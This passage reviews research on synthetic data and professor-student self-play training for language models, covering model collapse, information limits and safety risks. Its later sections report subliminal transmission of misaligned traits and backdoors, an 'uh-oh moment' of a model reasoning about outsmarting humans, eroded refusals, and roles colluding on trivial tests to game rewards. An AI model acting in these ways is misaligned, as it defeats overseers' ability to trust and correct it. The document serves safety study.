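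They also asked whether a developer with a fixed amount of computing power should use any of it to train on artificial data. Doing so did not lower the error on real text in any of their experiments, even when the alternative was to train on the same 100 million tokens repeatedly. When the warm-up was added to the normal training instead of replacing part of it, it helped models that had only 50 or 100 million tokens of real text, but not those that had a billion. The models also lost their skill on the artificial data soon after switching to real text.

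Stern and colleagues tested cellular automata, nested brackets, an artificial look-up task and computer code, but not data from a professor that adapts to its student, which might transfer better. However, the self-play experiment used the conditions most favourable to a warm-up. Its text collection was 255 million bytes, or very roughly 60 million ordinary tokens, and the comparison did not count the compute used for the warm-up. A developer short of text would need to know whether the advantage holds with billions of tokens and equal total compute, but no one has yet tested this with self-play.

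## Model collapse and what a closed loop can add

Levine's networks started from random weights, so they had no human knowledge to lose. Most professor and student systems start from a base model, which can gradually lose what it learned from people if it is repeatedly trained on model output. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) showed this happening in a small language model and made "model collapse" a widely used term.

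### Nine generations of copies

The researchers further trained OPT-125m, a Meta model with 125 million parameters, on a collection of Wikipedia articles. They cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model continue each block for another 64. Each model's continuations became the training text for the next model, for nine generations. They ran the experiment five times.

The researchers measured each model's perplexity on real articles, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model chooses between at each step. Training on real articles lowered OPT-125m's perplexity from 115 to 34. Models trained only on generated text did 20 to 28 points worse than that. When the researchers kept a random 10% of the real articles in each generation's training data, performance fell only slightly.

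Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model continued with a muddled account of church architecture, while the ninth generation produced a list of jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails. Penalising the models for repeating themselves made later generations worse, so repetition did not cause the decline. The worst of these models still predicted Wikipedia far better than OPT-125m had at the start, so "collapse" here means that the models got substantially worse, not that they stopped working.

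### How rare things disappear

Shumailov and colleagues name three sources of error. The main one is that each generation learns from a limited sample. In addition, a network may be unable to represent the data exactly, and training may not find the best version of the network.

Suppose 1% of a model's training problems are about knots, and the model reproduces every proportion perfectly. If it writes 100 problems, the chance that none of them is about knots is

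0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

Because those 100 problems include no knot problems, a model trained only on them will never write one, and no later generation can recover the topic. If knot problems survive the first round, they can still disappear in the next. The chance that they are gone is about 53% after two rounds and approaches 99% in the long run. In the remaining 1% of cases, knot problems replace everything else, because sampling of this kind always ends with a single type.

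Larger samples slow the loss. A sample of 1,000 problems has only about a 1 in 23,000 chance of missing a topic that makes up 1% of the problems, but it has the same 37% chance of missing one that makes up 0.1%.

Real language models rarely give anything a probability of exactly zero, so a lost topic can sometimes return. In *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, Le (2026) tested how well the sampling arithmetic describes real models. Simple models that count word sequences, trained on Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* or *Moby-Dick* and then on their own output, lost about four fifths of their rare words in 12 generations. The arithmetic predicted the surviving share to within three percentage points throughout.

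For OPT-125m, the arithmetic predicted that 33% of rare words would survive ten generations, and 59% did. Each generation started again from Meta's original weights, which probably restored some of the missing words. Perplexity still rose from 47 to 102. It levelled off at 68 with 10% fresh human text in every generation, and at 52 with 50%.

### Keeping the old data

In these experiments, each generation's output replaced most or all of the earlier data. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, asked what happens when developers add the new output to the old data instead. They trained language models of 9 to 125 million parameters from scratch on a collection of simple children's stories. Error rose from generation to generation when new stories replaced old ones, but stayed level or fell when the old stories remained. (GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written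 the original stories, so even the "real" data in this test came from models.)

The researchers also proved the difference for linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data. If c is the first model's error, the error after n generations is

c × n when new data replace the old, and

c × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²) when all the data accumulate.

The second sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. Data from generation i make up 1/i of the collection when they arrive, so their random errors shift the new model only 1/i as much, and squaring gives 1/i². The table shows the error as a multiple of c. In its middle column, each generation discards all earlier data but writes a collection as large as the accumulated one would have been.

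| Generations | Replace the data | Replace with ever larger sets | Keep everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |

More synthetic data therefore slows the growth in error, but the error has a limit only when the original data are kept. That limit is still above 1, so the added data never make the model better than it was at the start. The same strategy slowed the decline of an image generator but did not stop it, and the faces it generated gradually lost details such as glasses.

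Much of the later dispute is about what to call these results. *Position* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) found eight definitions of model collapse in 28 papers. In one experiment, an image generator's error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The group that ran it counted any increase in error as collapse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues reserved the term for error that grows without limit, so they cited the same result as evidence that collapse had been avoided. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the most alarming predictions rest on the false assumption that developers delete their old data, but they consider the loss of rare content a real threat.

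*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) still calls collapse inevitable for models trained only on synthetic data. This agrees with Gerstgrasser and colleagues, whose remedy needs the original data. *Position* (2026), a different paper from the one by Schaeffer and colleagues, objects that gathering more data helps only communities that can afford it.

### Loops that filter and reward

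In all these experiments, each model was trained to imitate an unselected sample of earlier output. A professor and student loop discards much of its output and rewards only some of the rest, so neither the collapse results nor the reply to them applies directly.

Selecting synthetic examples using outside information can reverse the result. In *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024), a model trained on 10 million unfiltered synthetic examples, 50 times as many as its generator had learned from, did worse than the generator. Keeping the examples closest to the correct solutions made the new model better than the generator, even when the selection was far from perfect. On a scale where 0.5 is random selection and 1 is perfect, the turning point was about 0.6.

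Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, studied many rounds of retraining in which an outside verifier, either a person or a better model, accepts or rejects each example. They trained an image generator on 500 handwritten digits, then retrained it 40 times on its own accepted output. Its digits ended up looking about as good as those from a generator trained on all 60,000 real images.

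They also proved, again for linear regression, that the student ends up with the verifier's beliefs. Suppose the true slope of a line is 2.0, and the verifier's beliefs centre on 2.1. A student that starts at 1.5 improves until it reaches 2.0, then gets worse as it continues towards 2.1. A stricter verifier changes how fast the student moves but not where it ends. Similarly, the student in J-Zero, which was trained with a frozen judge, stopped improving after about three rounds. A proof assistant is not biased about which proofs are valid, so it doesn't limit the student in this way.

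Selection without outside information can speed up collapse. Le had OPT-125m write twice as much text as it needed and keep the half it assigned the highest probability. After ten generations, 5% of the rare words remained, compared with 57% when it kept a random half. Majority voting has a similar bias because it favors whichever answer is already most common. Le did not test filters based on rewards or correctness, but *Spend Wisely* (2025) describes a mathematics experiment in which a reward model selected the training data. With the same amount of data each round, the student improved and then got worse. Increasing the amount each round generally prevented this, although some students still declined after very long training.

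Many loops, including Absolute Zero, also store old problems, but most of these are invented. The loops retain human data mainly through the model's weights, which they continue to train. Le's experiments suggest that this gives mixed protection. In one, OPT-125m learned where 2,000 fictional people lived. Its training text was 30% fresh and 70% written by the previous generation. Models that continued from the previous generation's weights recalled 65% of the facts, while those that restarted from Meta's weights recalled 19%. But on research abstracts, continuing from the previous weights made the models worse at predicting rare words.

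### What processing can't add

Each of Le's fictional people lives in one of 50 cities. A model trained on no text about one of these people will name the right city about 2% of the time. It can generate a thousand essays about her, answer its own questions and take a vote among its answers, but its accuracy will stay the same because nothing in its weights depends on where she lives.

The general rule is the data processing inequality. Let W be the facts about the world, M the model and Y anything the model produces without further outside input. Then

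I(W; Y) ≤ I(W; M),

where I(W; Y) is the amount by which knowing Y reduces uncertainty about W. The output can't contain more information about the world than the model does. Sampling at random makes the output more varied, but the random choices have no connection to the facts. A closed loop can therefore repeat or lose facts, but it can't add any.

Grounding avoids this limit by supplying new input. Picking one city out of 50 takes about 5.6 bits of information, and one sentence in a document can provide all of it. A checker that only marks a guess right or wrong provides about 0.14 bits on the first try, because the mark is nearly always "wrong". A model can therefore learn facts from marks, but much more slowly than from reading.

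### What computation can add

The inequality doesn't account for the computation needed to work things out. The rules of Go determine the best move in every position, so by this measure, someone who knows the rules learns nothing from being told the best move. Yet a beginner who knows the rules still plays badly, and AlphaGo Zero needed 40 days of computation to reach its strongest play from the same rules.

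Proofs and the outputs of programs also follow from information the student already has. The student could work out a Python program's output from the code, but running the program is still useful if the student makes mistakes. A closed loop can in principle improve at any question whose answer follows from what the model already knows. Whether it does depends on whether its computation is reliable. The answers to R-Zero's arithmetic questions follow from the rules of arithmetic, but its pseudo-labels still became less accurate every round.

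### Learnable information

Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* that a loop keeps improving only if the data it produces contain more learnable information each round. Their measure of learnable information takes limited computing power into account.

To define this for some data X, they consider every model P that fits within a fixed number of parameters and a fixed amount of computation, and choose the one that minimises

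|P| + E[log 1/P(X)].

Here |P| is the length of the model's description, and the second term is the average amount of the data that the model fails to predict. The learnable information, or epiplexity, is |P| for the chosen model. Levine and colleagues also used this measure. A string of 1s needs only a tiny model, and so does a string of random digits, because no larger model would predict it better. When data contain a lot of learnable information, a long and detailed model predicts them better than a short one. The amount depends on the learner, since a pattern that a large model can find may look random to a small one.

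In practice, Liu and colleagues train a student on the data and measure how much its error on each token falls between its first exposure to that token and the end of training. If four tokens have errors of 5, 4, 3 and 2 bits at first and 1 bit each afterwards, the learnable information is 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 10 bits. Random tokens that have the same error before and after training contribute nothing.

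The paper sets three conditions for lasting improvement:

- **Asymmetry.** Setting and marking problems must be easier than solving them, and the professor and the marking must improve as the student does.
- **Growing capacity.** The student needs more parameters or more time to reason as the data become richer.
- **Information seeking.** The system must look for outside material that suits the student's current level, because a fixed collection eventually runs out.

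Both experiments use Absolute Zero's three kinds of coding problem. In the first, different models acted as the professor and wrote problems for students of different sizes. Problems from stronger professors contained more learnable information, and induction problems, where the student writes the program, contained much more than the other two kinds. As the students got larger, the amount of learnable information rose and then fell, which the researchers attribute to the largest students memorising the data. In the second experiment, learnable information fluctuated widely during self-play without rising steadily, while the student got worse and the professor's problems became less varied.

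These results show that one kind of loop failed to produce richer data, but they don't show that all three conditions are necessary. The researchers did not build a system that met all three, or test the effect of removing each one. AlphaGo Zero is a counterexample to the second and third conditions, because it improved for 40 days with a network of fixed size and no outside material beyond the rules. Levine's professor also wrote programs with rising epiplexity without reading any documents. The third condition is much better supported for facts, where the data processing inequality makes outside input necessary. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that epiplexity is a recent measure that has not been widely validated, and that it can count structure that is useless for the task.

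### Different wording, same skill

The R-Diverse experiments show how a loop runs out of new material for the student. To measure repetition, Li and colleagues had GPT-4o compare each new question with the three most similar ones from earlier rounds. The share of R-Zero's questions that repeated an old one rose from 71% to 84% during the run. By the fifth round, the student's mathematics average had fallen to 42.9, almost the same as the base model's 42.6.

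R-Diverse penalises a question for its similarity to the closest old question and for its average similarity to all old questions. If only the first penalty applied, a professor could avoid it by writing slightly different questions on a topic it had already covered many times. With both penalties, the share of repeats fell from 59% to 53%. The next table shows the results of removing parts of the system.

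| Version, starting from Qwen3-4B-Base | Mathematics average |
|---|---|
| Full R-Diverse | 52.6 |
| Student doesn't practise on old questions | 51.2 |
| Similarity judged by wording, not by the program that solves the question | 50.5 |
| No memory of earlier rounds | 49.6 |

Remembering earlier rounds made the most difference. The questions also kept getting harder, so the extra variety did not come from easier material. But more than half still repeated old questions. The method also works only for questions that a program can solve, and Li and colleagues don't have an equivalent for essays or advice.

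### Agents that copy each other

Language models can also narrow their search without any training. *From Solo to Social Learning* (Jha, Kleiman-Weiner and Jaques, 2026) studied groups of agents that could copy each other while working on their own tasks. The setting had no professor, and the models' weights never changed.

In the first experiment, ten agents chose repeatedly among 25 options with unknown average payoffs. Before choosing, an agent could look at another agent's last choice and its payoff. A simple hand-written rule earned more when it could look, but three language models showed no clear benefit, and one of them, GPT-OSS-20B, earned 21% less. In 93% of cases, the option a GPT-OSS-20B agent copied was better than the best one it had found alone. But the group soon settled on a few good options and stopped trying the rest, so it missed better ones. Forcing agents to explore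 alone 15% of the time increased variety but didn't give the groups a reliable advantage over agents that always worked alone.

In the second experiment, groups of five agents wrote and revised instructions for themselves over 49 rounds to get better at fulfilling requests with several exact requirements. The researchers traced each agent's final instructions back to the first revision they came from.

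| Model | Separate origins among five agents, working alone | Separate origins, with copying | Accuracy gain from copying at equal cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4.8 | 1 | 0.1 ± 0.4 points |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 5 | 2.3 | 1.0 ± 0.9 points |

Copying sharply reduced variety but had no significant effect on accuracy, so a developer who looked only at scores would not have noticed the loss. The loss might matter more in a longer run, once the group had used up its one or two starting ideas, but the experiment was too short to tell. Timing also mattered. GLM agents that spread four looks at their peers across the run finished 2.4 points ahead of agents that used all four in the first ten rounds, when the others had found less worth copying.

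### Sutton's objection

Rich Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, and Khurram Javed object to synthetic data altogether. In *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sequoia Capital's interview about their company, Oak Lab, they call it "a big mistake". Their reason is the big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator. An agent's picture of the world will always be approximate, so the agent has to keep correcting it from experience.

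When none of Le's fictional people moved between generations, models that continued from earlier weights reached 65% accuracy, compared with 55% for models trained only on current text. When 40% of the people moved to another city, the models that continued from earlier weights fell to 28% and gave an outdated address for 21% of people, while those trained only on current text stayed at about 53%. Restarting from Meta's weights did worse still, at 12%.

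The strongest answer is that in some subjects the simulator is exact. The rules of Go define the game completely, and a proof that follows Lean's rules is valid however complicated the rest of the world is. Some skills learned in simple settings also carry over to other tasks. For example, practicing on invented programs made Absolute Zero better at mathematics.

This answer doesn't help much with medicine or business. A professor that invents patients can only vary what it has already learned about disease, and a student that learns to treat those patients will learn the professor's mistakes. Documents bring in outside knowledge, but they go out of date. Sutton's argument is a good reason to keep adding fresh experience in these subjects, but it doesn't show that invented practice is useless alongside that experience. Pilots, for example, learn from simulators that leave out most of the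 world before they fly real aircraft.

### New ability or more reliable ability

Researchers still dispute whether reinforcement learning teaches a model to solve new problems or only makes it more reliable at those it could already solve. Absolute Zero seems mainly to have improved reliability, since Chae and colleagues found that the original models caught up with the trained ones when both had many attempts at each problem.

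Sampling helps explain this result. If a model uses a good but unusual method in 1% of its attempts, a group of eight attempts will miss that method 92% of the time. Training then strengthens whichever more common methods succeed, and the unusual one may become even rarer. The same mechanism removes rare topics in model collapse. Liu and colleagues also cite research in which training raised scores by leading models to draw on memorised material instead of improving their reasoning.

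Other experiments suggest that training can give a model new abilities. Given 3,200 attempts at each high-school competition problem, the theorem prover STP solved a share about eight percentage points higher than its starting model did, a much larger gain than ordinary reinforcement learning produced. That many attempts should have revealed most of what the starting model could do. However, STP's invented theorems account for only part of the gain.

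The newest evidence, from 2026, comes from problems that the student had repeatedly failed. On hard MATH problems, students that practised on SOAR's invented questions solved about twice as many as students trained directly on them. GASP solved some programming problems that ordinary reinforcement learning had not. The students might have solved the same problems without this training if given millions of attempts, so the results can't prove that the ability is entirely new. But they show that well-chosen practice can help a student solve problems that it still fails after training on them directly.

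The distinction matters less for long tasks. If a proof takes 20 steps and the student gets each one right half the time, it will complete the proof about once in a million attempts. If training raises its success rate to 95% per step, it will complete the proof about 36% of the time, although it has only become more reliable at steps it could already do. A student that practised only on the whole proof would almost never earn a reward, but a professor can set the steps as separate problems.

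## Hidden traits and unsupervised problem-setting: the safety risks

Tests of mathematics and coding show whether a student has become more capable, but not whether training has also changed its preferences or made it more willing to help with something dangerous. One possible cause of such changes is subliminal learning, in which one model passes a trait to another through data with no visible connection to the trait. Cloud, Le and colleagues first described it in July 2025, and *Nature* published a later version of their paper in April 2026.

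### Number sequences that carry a preference

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with openly available models. It has four steps:

1. The researchers tell a model that it loves wolves and thinks about them all the time. This source model (the teacher, in these papers) then continues lists such as 378, 232, 489, 550 with more three-digit numbers.
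2. Software discards any reply that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. A student that starts as a copy of the same model, without the instruction about wolves, trains to imitate 10,000 of the remaining replies.
4. The researchers ask the student about its favourite animal, using 50 prompts with 100 answers to each.

They trained the student with LoRA, a low-compute method that freezes the original weights and adds small matrices to them. The rank of these matrices limits how much they can change the model. The table shows how often Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct mentioned a wolf.

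| Before training | Rank 2 | Rank 8 | Rank 32 | Rank 128 | Rank 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.9% | 1.0% | 20.8% | 50.4% | 37.1% | 10.3% |

The effect disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights instead of using LoRA. It also depended on the instruction at the top of the conversation. The rank-32 student had trained with Qwen's standard instruction, which tells the model its name. It mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers with that instruction and 12.9% without it. Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is a fragile artefact of such settings. Their explanation may not cover the original paper's most reliable results, which came from OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its training service works.

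Harmful traits can pass the same way. The title of Hughes's news report on the study, *The best solution is to murder him in his sleep*, gives an idea of how harmful they can be. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) reports that students became misaligned (they gave harmful answers) after training on numbers, code or written reasoning from a misaligned model. Other researchers found that paraphrasing the data did not stop traits from passing to students. In another case, removing every episode in which a model had cheated on its tasks did not prevent misalignment in a model trained on the rest.

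According to Nature Asia, Cloud and colleagues acknowledged that the traits they studied, such as favourite animals and trees, were simple. *Beyond Owls* (2026) has since found that unrelated data can also transmit skills. One student's accuracy at counting letters rose from 27.3% to 59.8%. The paper also reports that backdoors, behaviours that appear only under a particular condition, transferred.

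### Why a shared starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues found the effect mainly when the source model and the student started from the same weights. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) describes their theoretical result as explaining this for a single small training step.

Let d be the small change in weights that gave the source model its trait. Take any unrelated input, such as a list of numbers, and let J record how strongly the output responds to each weight. The source model's output then differs from the student's by about J · d. If training reduces the square of this gap, it changes the student's weights by η(J · d)J, where η is the step size. The product of this change with d shows whether the student moves towards the trait:

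d · η(J · d)J = η(J · d)².

A square can't be negative, so the student moves towards the trait or stays level with it, whatever the input is about.

For example, suppose there are two weights, d is (0.3, 0.1), J is (1, −1) and η is 1. The gap is 0.2, and training changes the student's weights by (0.2, −0.2). The second weight moves the wrong way, but the product with d is still +0.04. A student with different starting weights could have a J of (−1, 1) for the same input. Closing the same gap would then change its weights by (−0.2, 0.2), and the product would be −0.04, a move away from the trait.

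This condition is common in professor and student systems. R-Zero, SOAR and Dr. Zero all begin with two copies of one model. The copies start with the same traits, so the risk arises only if the professor's training later gives it a trait that the student lacks. In Absolute Zero, one network plays both roles, so any change to the professor's weights also changes the student's, and a trait doesn't need a hidden channel to pass between them.

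### From imitation to rewards

In these experiments, the student learned to imitate another model's text. Most professor and student systems instead reward the student's own attempts, which gives a trait much less opportunity to pass to the student.

Askin and colleagues trained source models to give harmful answers on medicine, finance or sport. The student models started from the original, well-behaved model and wrote their own answers to harmless prompts. The source model supplied only the probability it gave to each token. The students still became misaligned, and more so than when they copied the source model's answers. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) found a similar effect with animal preferences. After training on about 5,000 of the student's own samples, the median increase in the favoured animal's probability was between 0.09 and 0.31, depending on the animal.

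A probability for every token still gives the student far more information than a single score for a whole answer. Kim and Choi (2026) tested single scores in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*. Their students, with one to two billion parameters, wrote lists of made-up words or numbers. The judge was a version of the student's model that the researchers had either told to love one animal or trained to prefer it. It scored each list by the probability it assigned to that list, and the student trained on these scores with GRPO. To separate the effect of the animal preference from other changes, Kim and Choi trained a second student from the same starting point, with a judge that preferred a different animal, and compared the two.

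Of 46 valid combinations of student, animals and set-up, 17 showed a statistically clear shift towards the judge's animal. The shifts were small, typically changing the relative probability of the two animals' names by about 6 or 7%. The animals that students named in their answers changed in only two combinations. When the researchers removed the difference between the two judges' scores, the transfer disappeared. They also detected no transfer when the judge came from another model family or was a larger model.

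Kim and Choi then used judges that preferred rude, harsh or persuasive answers. Six of 12 combinations showed a clear effect at the end of training, but two of those moved away from the judge's preference. The choices implied by the students' answers shifted by one percentage point at most.

A reward can therefore carry a hidden trait, although the evidence so far comes from very small models and one kind of score. The result is most relevant to systems such as J-Zero and Language Self-Play, in which a model scores the answers. It is less relevant to systems that check answers with a Python interpreter, which has no preferences to pass on. A professor might still transmit a trait through its choice of problems, but none of these experiments tests that.

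### The "uh-oh moment"

The best-known warning about professor and student training comes from Absolute Zero, in which Zhao and colleagues reported a worrying piece of reasoning that they called the "uh-oh moment". At step 132 of training, Llama-3.1-8B, acting as the professor, wrote a plan for a "ludicrous and convoluted" function that other models would struggle to predict. It gave the aim as "to outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans".

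The paper mentions "several instances" of worrying reasoning from this model, but it gives no count and prints only one. The printed passage also resembles the professor's instructions, which asked for a problem "meant to be an I.Q. test" that a "test subject" would find hard. A model that exaggerates this request could produce such a passage without any lasting aim. Researchers would have to count such reasoning before and after training to find out whether self-play made it more common. Zhao and colleagues concluded only that these systems still need oversight.

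### Refusals before and after self-play

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) gave harmful requests to the published 7B and 14B Absolute Zero models and found that every one was less safe than the model it had started from. The researchers also trained two 7B models with Absolute Zero for 200 steps, tested them every 10 steps, and found that safety declined gradually. After self-play, 59.5% of one model's answers were safe. A short round of safety training raised this to 62.75%, which was still below the model's original level.

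Those models began as base models, which developers haven't yet trained to refuse harmful requests. Liu, Fu and Ho (2026), in *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors*, instead started with three small models that already refused reliably. They trained each for 500 steps with Absolute Zero and with another method, EVOL-RL, and tested them on 520 harmful requests. Refusal rates fell from 96–99% to about 70–75%, mostly in the first 200 steps.

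The invented problems may not have caused these declines, because other kinds of further training can also weaken refusals, even when the data is harmless. A fair comparison would train the same models for the same number of steps on human-written problems.

Shao and colleagues found similar losses in agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software. SEAgent, which operates a computer, sets itself harder tasks based on its recent failures. After training, it followed harmful instructions that it had previously refused and no longer avoided phishing websites. Such losses can also occur without changes to the weights. The refusal rate of a coding agent that only stored lessons from its past work fell from 99.4% to 54.4% on requests for malicious code after three rounds. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) also found that agents became easier to misuse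 after storing experience from harmless tasks, and that none recovered its original level of safety.

### Practice that nobody chose

When people write the problems, a developer can find out what a model has practised. In a professor and student system, the professor chooses the problems, and its reward usually doesn't depend on their subject. For example, a student could become skilled at finding security flaws just because those problems had the right pass rate. In a forum question about Absolute Zero, alapmi pointed out that many safety methods assume a fixed set of tasks, whereas in Absolute Zero the source of the tasks is part of the system being trained.

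Nobody appears to have measured a dangerous skill developing this way, so the risk is still theoretical. Two findings from Absolute Zero make it plausible. The professor's programs became more complex and more varied during training, although the reward measured neither. Practice on programs also raised mathematics scores more than programming scores, so a developer who tested only programming would have missed most of the improvement.

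Small biases might also grow from round to round. Quintin Pope, describing work with Owen Dudney and Roman Engeler, gives the example of a model that is slightly biased against a group of people and filters its successor's training data by removing texts it finds implausible. It will tend to remove favourable texts about that group, so the next model will be more biased and remove more of them. This is also an argument rather than an experimental result, but it applies to any preference that affects which data a model keeps or writes.

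### Problems that pay both roles and teach nothing

A professor and student might also settle on problems that reward both without teaching anything, such as problems with the answer hidden in them, especially if the two share weights. Absolute Zero's professor did sometimes give the answer away, but Zhao and colleagues didn't show that it had learned to do so to help the student.

Absolute Zero's rewards give the professor and student some common interest, because their combined reward rises with the student's pass rate. On a problem with pass rate p, the professor receives 1 − p and the student receives 1.5p − 0.5 on average, for a total of 0.5 + 0.5p. That total is 0.63 when the student succeeds a quarter of the time and 0.94 when it succeeds seven times out of eight. A model trained to increase the total would therefore write easy problems. But the software scores the two roles separately,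 so the professor gains nothing from the student's success. Zhao and colleagues call the relationship "mildly adversarial" because one role's reward often falls when the other's rises.

The danger is greater when a system rewards agreement. *Sci-CoE* (2026) considers a student paired with a model that writes tests for the student's answers and is rewarded when they pass. That model could write trivial tests, such as ones that only check whether an answer is in the right format. Almost every answer would then pass, so the student's high rewards would not show whether its answers were correct. The paper derives this from the reward formula and proposes a different reward to prevent it.

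A system can also stop teaching even when the professor and student do not cooperate. Lu and colleagues observed this in Search Self-play, their system for questions that need web searches. The professor normally earned nothing for a question that failed the checks. When the researchers deducted 0.1 instead, the number of valid questions fell almost to zero. The failure was hard to see from the student's reward, which kept rising because the student was practising the same stored questions repeatedly.

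### The case that the risks are modest

The risks from the systems built so far are probably modest. Most students practise on short programs, proofs or mathematics questions, and a checker without preferences marks many of their answers. Developers can store every problem and read it later. The traits that passed through a judge's scores had little effect on what students said, and Nief and colleagues found that even imitation transmitted traits unreliably.

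Misalignment may also be easy to reverse. When Askin and colleagues trained misaligned models on good answers to one kind of task in one subject, the rate of misaligned answers usually fell nearly to zero across many subjects. *TriPlay-RL* (2026) applies self-play itself to safety training.

However, Shao and colleagues' attempted repair recovered only 3.25 points, so Askin and colleagues' success may not carry over to self-play. Reading the problems also has limits. People could not have read all 3.6 million conjectures that the theorem prover STP produced, and a reader who checked every number in the subliminal learning experiments would have found nothing wrong. The argument that the risk is modest is also weaker when students practise on real software or the open web, where their skills are more directly useful for causing harm.

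### Ways to oversee a training loop

The simplest proposal is to test for safety throughout training rather than only at the end. Shao and colleagues recommend recording every change to the model, running safety tests before an updated version goes into use, and keeping earlier versions so that developers can return to one that passed.

Fixed tests find only the problems that someone thought to test for. Pope and colleagues therefore propose comparing each model with its predecessor without deciding in advance what to look for. Software would collect conversations with both models and group them by content, and another model would label the groups. If 90% of the texts in a group labelled "positive statements about geese" came from the newer model, training had probably made it more favourable towards geese. A developer could run this comparison after every round, although it could still miss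 a trait that rarely appears in conversation.

*Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) describes a method for finding unknown traits in the weights. The method relies on the finding that a source model passes on the same trait whatever task it writes data for. If students train on its data for several tasks, the trait should appear in all the resulting weight changes, while the effects of each task should differ. The method was designed for imitation. Traits transfer much more weakly through rewards, so they may be harder to detect there.

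Developers can also test a judge before training begins. Kim and Choi measured whether a disposition affected the judge's scores and whether those scores would push the student towards it. In the experiments with rude, harsh and persuasive judges, these measurements identified the three combinations where no transfer occurred and predicted the initial direction of the other nine, but they did not reliably predict the final direction because two combinations reversed during training. Developers can also use a judge from a different model family, since Kim and Choi detected no transfer from such judges, but Zhou's experiments suggest that this would not stop students from learning to please a judge.

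Liu, Fu and Ho try to prevent the loss of refusals during training. They identify the internal features that most increase the chance of a refusal, which make up less than 2% of the total, and penalise changes to them. They report that this preserves refusals better than adding a safety score to the reward, with little loss of ability. The method protects only the behaviour that those features control.

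Auditing the professor's problems would be a direct response to the loss of human choice. After each round, a developer could sort a sample of the problems by subject, check whether sensitive subjects were becoming more common, and test the student on those subjects. The studies discussed so far mainly measure the difficulty, variety and correctness of invented problems, which would not reveal a shift toward sensitive subjects.
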